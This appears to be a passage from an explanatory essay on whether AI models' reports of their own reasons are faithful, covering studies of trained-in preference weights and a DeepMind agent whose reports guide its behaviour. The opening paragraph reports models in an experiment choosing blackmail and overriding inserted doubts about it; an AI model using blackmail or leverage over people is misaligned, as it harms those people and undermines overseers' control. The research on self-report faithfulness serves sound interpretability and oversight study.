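The same study gives a reason for caution about Okcu and colleagues' added sentence. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts about blackmail and let the models continue, the models mostly ignored or overrode them. Doubts that a model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. A sentence's apparent effect therefore depends on who wrote it and on whether the model can go on to contradict it.

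### Self-reports checked against known weights

Nobody knows the true reasons for most of a model's choices, which makes it hard to check what the model says about them. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got round this by training reasons into the models. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays. The right choice in each case was the option with the highest weighted score,

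$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is how an option does on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight that the researchers had drawn at random.

Suppose the weights for flats are 5 for natural light and 1 for quiet. A flat that rates 2 for light and 9 for quiet scores 19, and one that rates 4 and 3 scores 23, so the model learns to pick the second. The training examples showed which option to pick but never stated the weights. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave to each attribute. The reported weights had a correlation of roughly 0.5 with the real ones. Training the models to report their weights accurately for some kinds of choice raised the correlation to roughly 0.75 for other kinds. The training also improved their reports of preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

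Because the weights were random, the explanation that Nisbett and Bellows gave for people's reports can't account for the model's. A model can't infer from common sense that it gives light five times as much weight as quiet. Drawing the weights at random also amounts to an intervention on the model's reasons, and its reports changed along with its choices.

The weights that the model learned affect both its report and its choice, so the report can predict the choice without causing it, as a barometer reading can predict a storm. Such a report is still useful, and an honest report of one's reasons may not need to be more than that. But we don't know how the models arrived at their reports. A model might work out which flat it would pick from each of a few imagined pairs, then infer its weights from those choices, much as an observer would. The reports are also far from exact, since even a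 correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40 per cent of the variation in the weights unexplained.

### Reports that a system acts on

The reports from Plunkett and colleagues' models are supposed to fit the models' choices, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example. In 2022, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz at DeepMind tried to build a system whose reports would guide its choices, like the shopper's list. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, they call a report "correlationally faithful" if the system's behaviour agrees with it, and "causally faithful" if changing the report changes the behaviour to match.

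The agent searched five virtual rooms for a duck with a particular name tag. Each of the four outer rooms held one duck. When the agent touched a duck, it went back to the middle room and got a new name to look for, and one time in ten the tags changed places. To do well, it had to remember which tag was where. A decoder, a kind of probe, turned the agent's memory into a report, such as which room that memory placed each tag in.

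The reports matched where the agent went but could not affect its movements, because the agent never received them. Feeding each report back to the agent as an input made almost no difference. The agent's memory already held the same information, so it had nothing to gain by learning to use the report.

Roy and colleagues solved this by resetting the agent's memory at random moments in training. Each reset returned the memory to its state at the start of the episode and left the agent only its latest report, which it then had to use to find the right duck quickly. They also tried two methods that didn't rely on reward. One trained the reset agent to recover its lost memory, and the other trained it to act as it would have without the reset.

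They then planted reports that the duck was in a randomly chosen room, and checked whether the agent went there. All three methods made the agent go there much more often than feeding the report back had, and training by reward worked best. When the reports were sentences, the effect was weaker and the method of recovering lost memories failed.

A planted report can be wrong about where the duck is and still correctly explain why the agent went to that room. But the reports cover only where the agent thinks things are. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also have to mention the agent's goals and plans, which they did not train it to report.

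The test is also limited because a planted report only had an effect when the researchers reset the agent's memory at the same time. The results therefore show that the agent acts on its report when it has no other information. On an ordinary trip, the agent's memory holds the same information as the report, so the report may have no effect on what the agent does.
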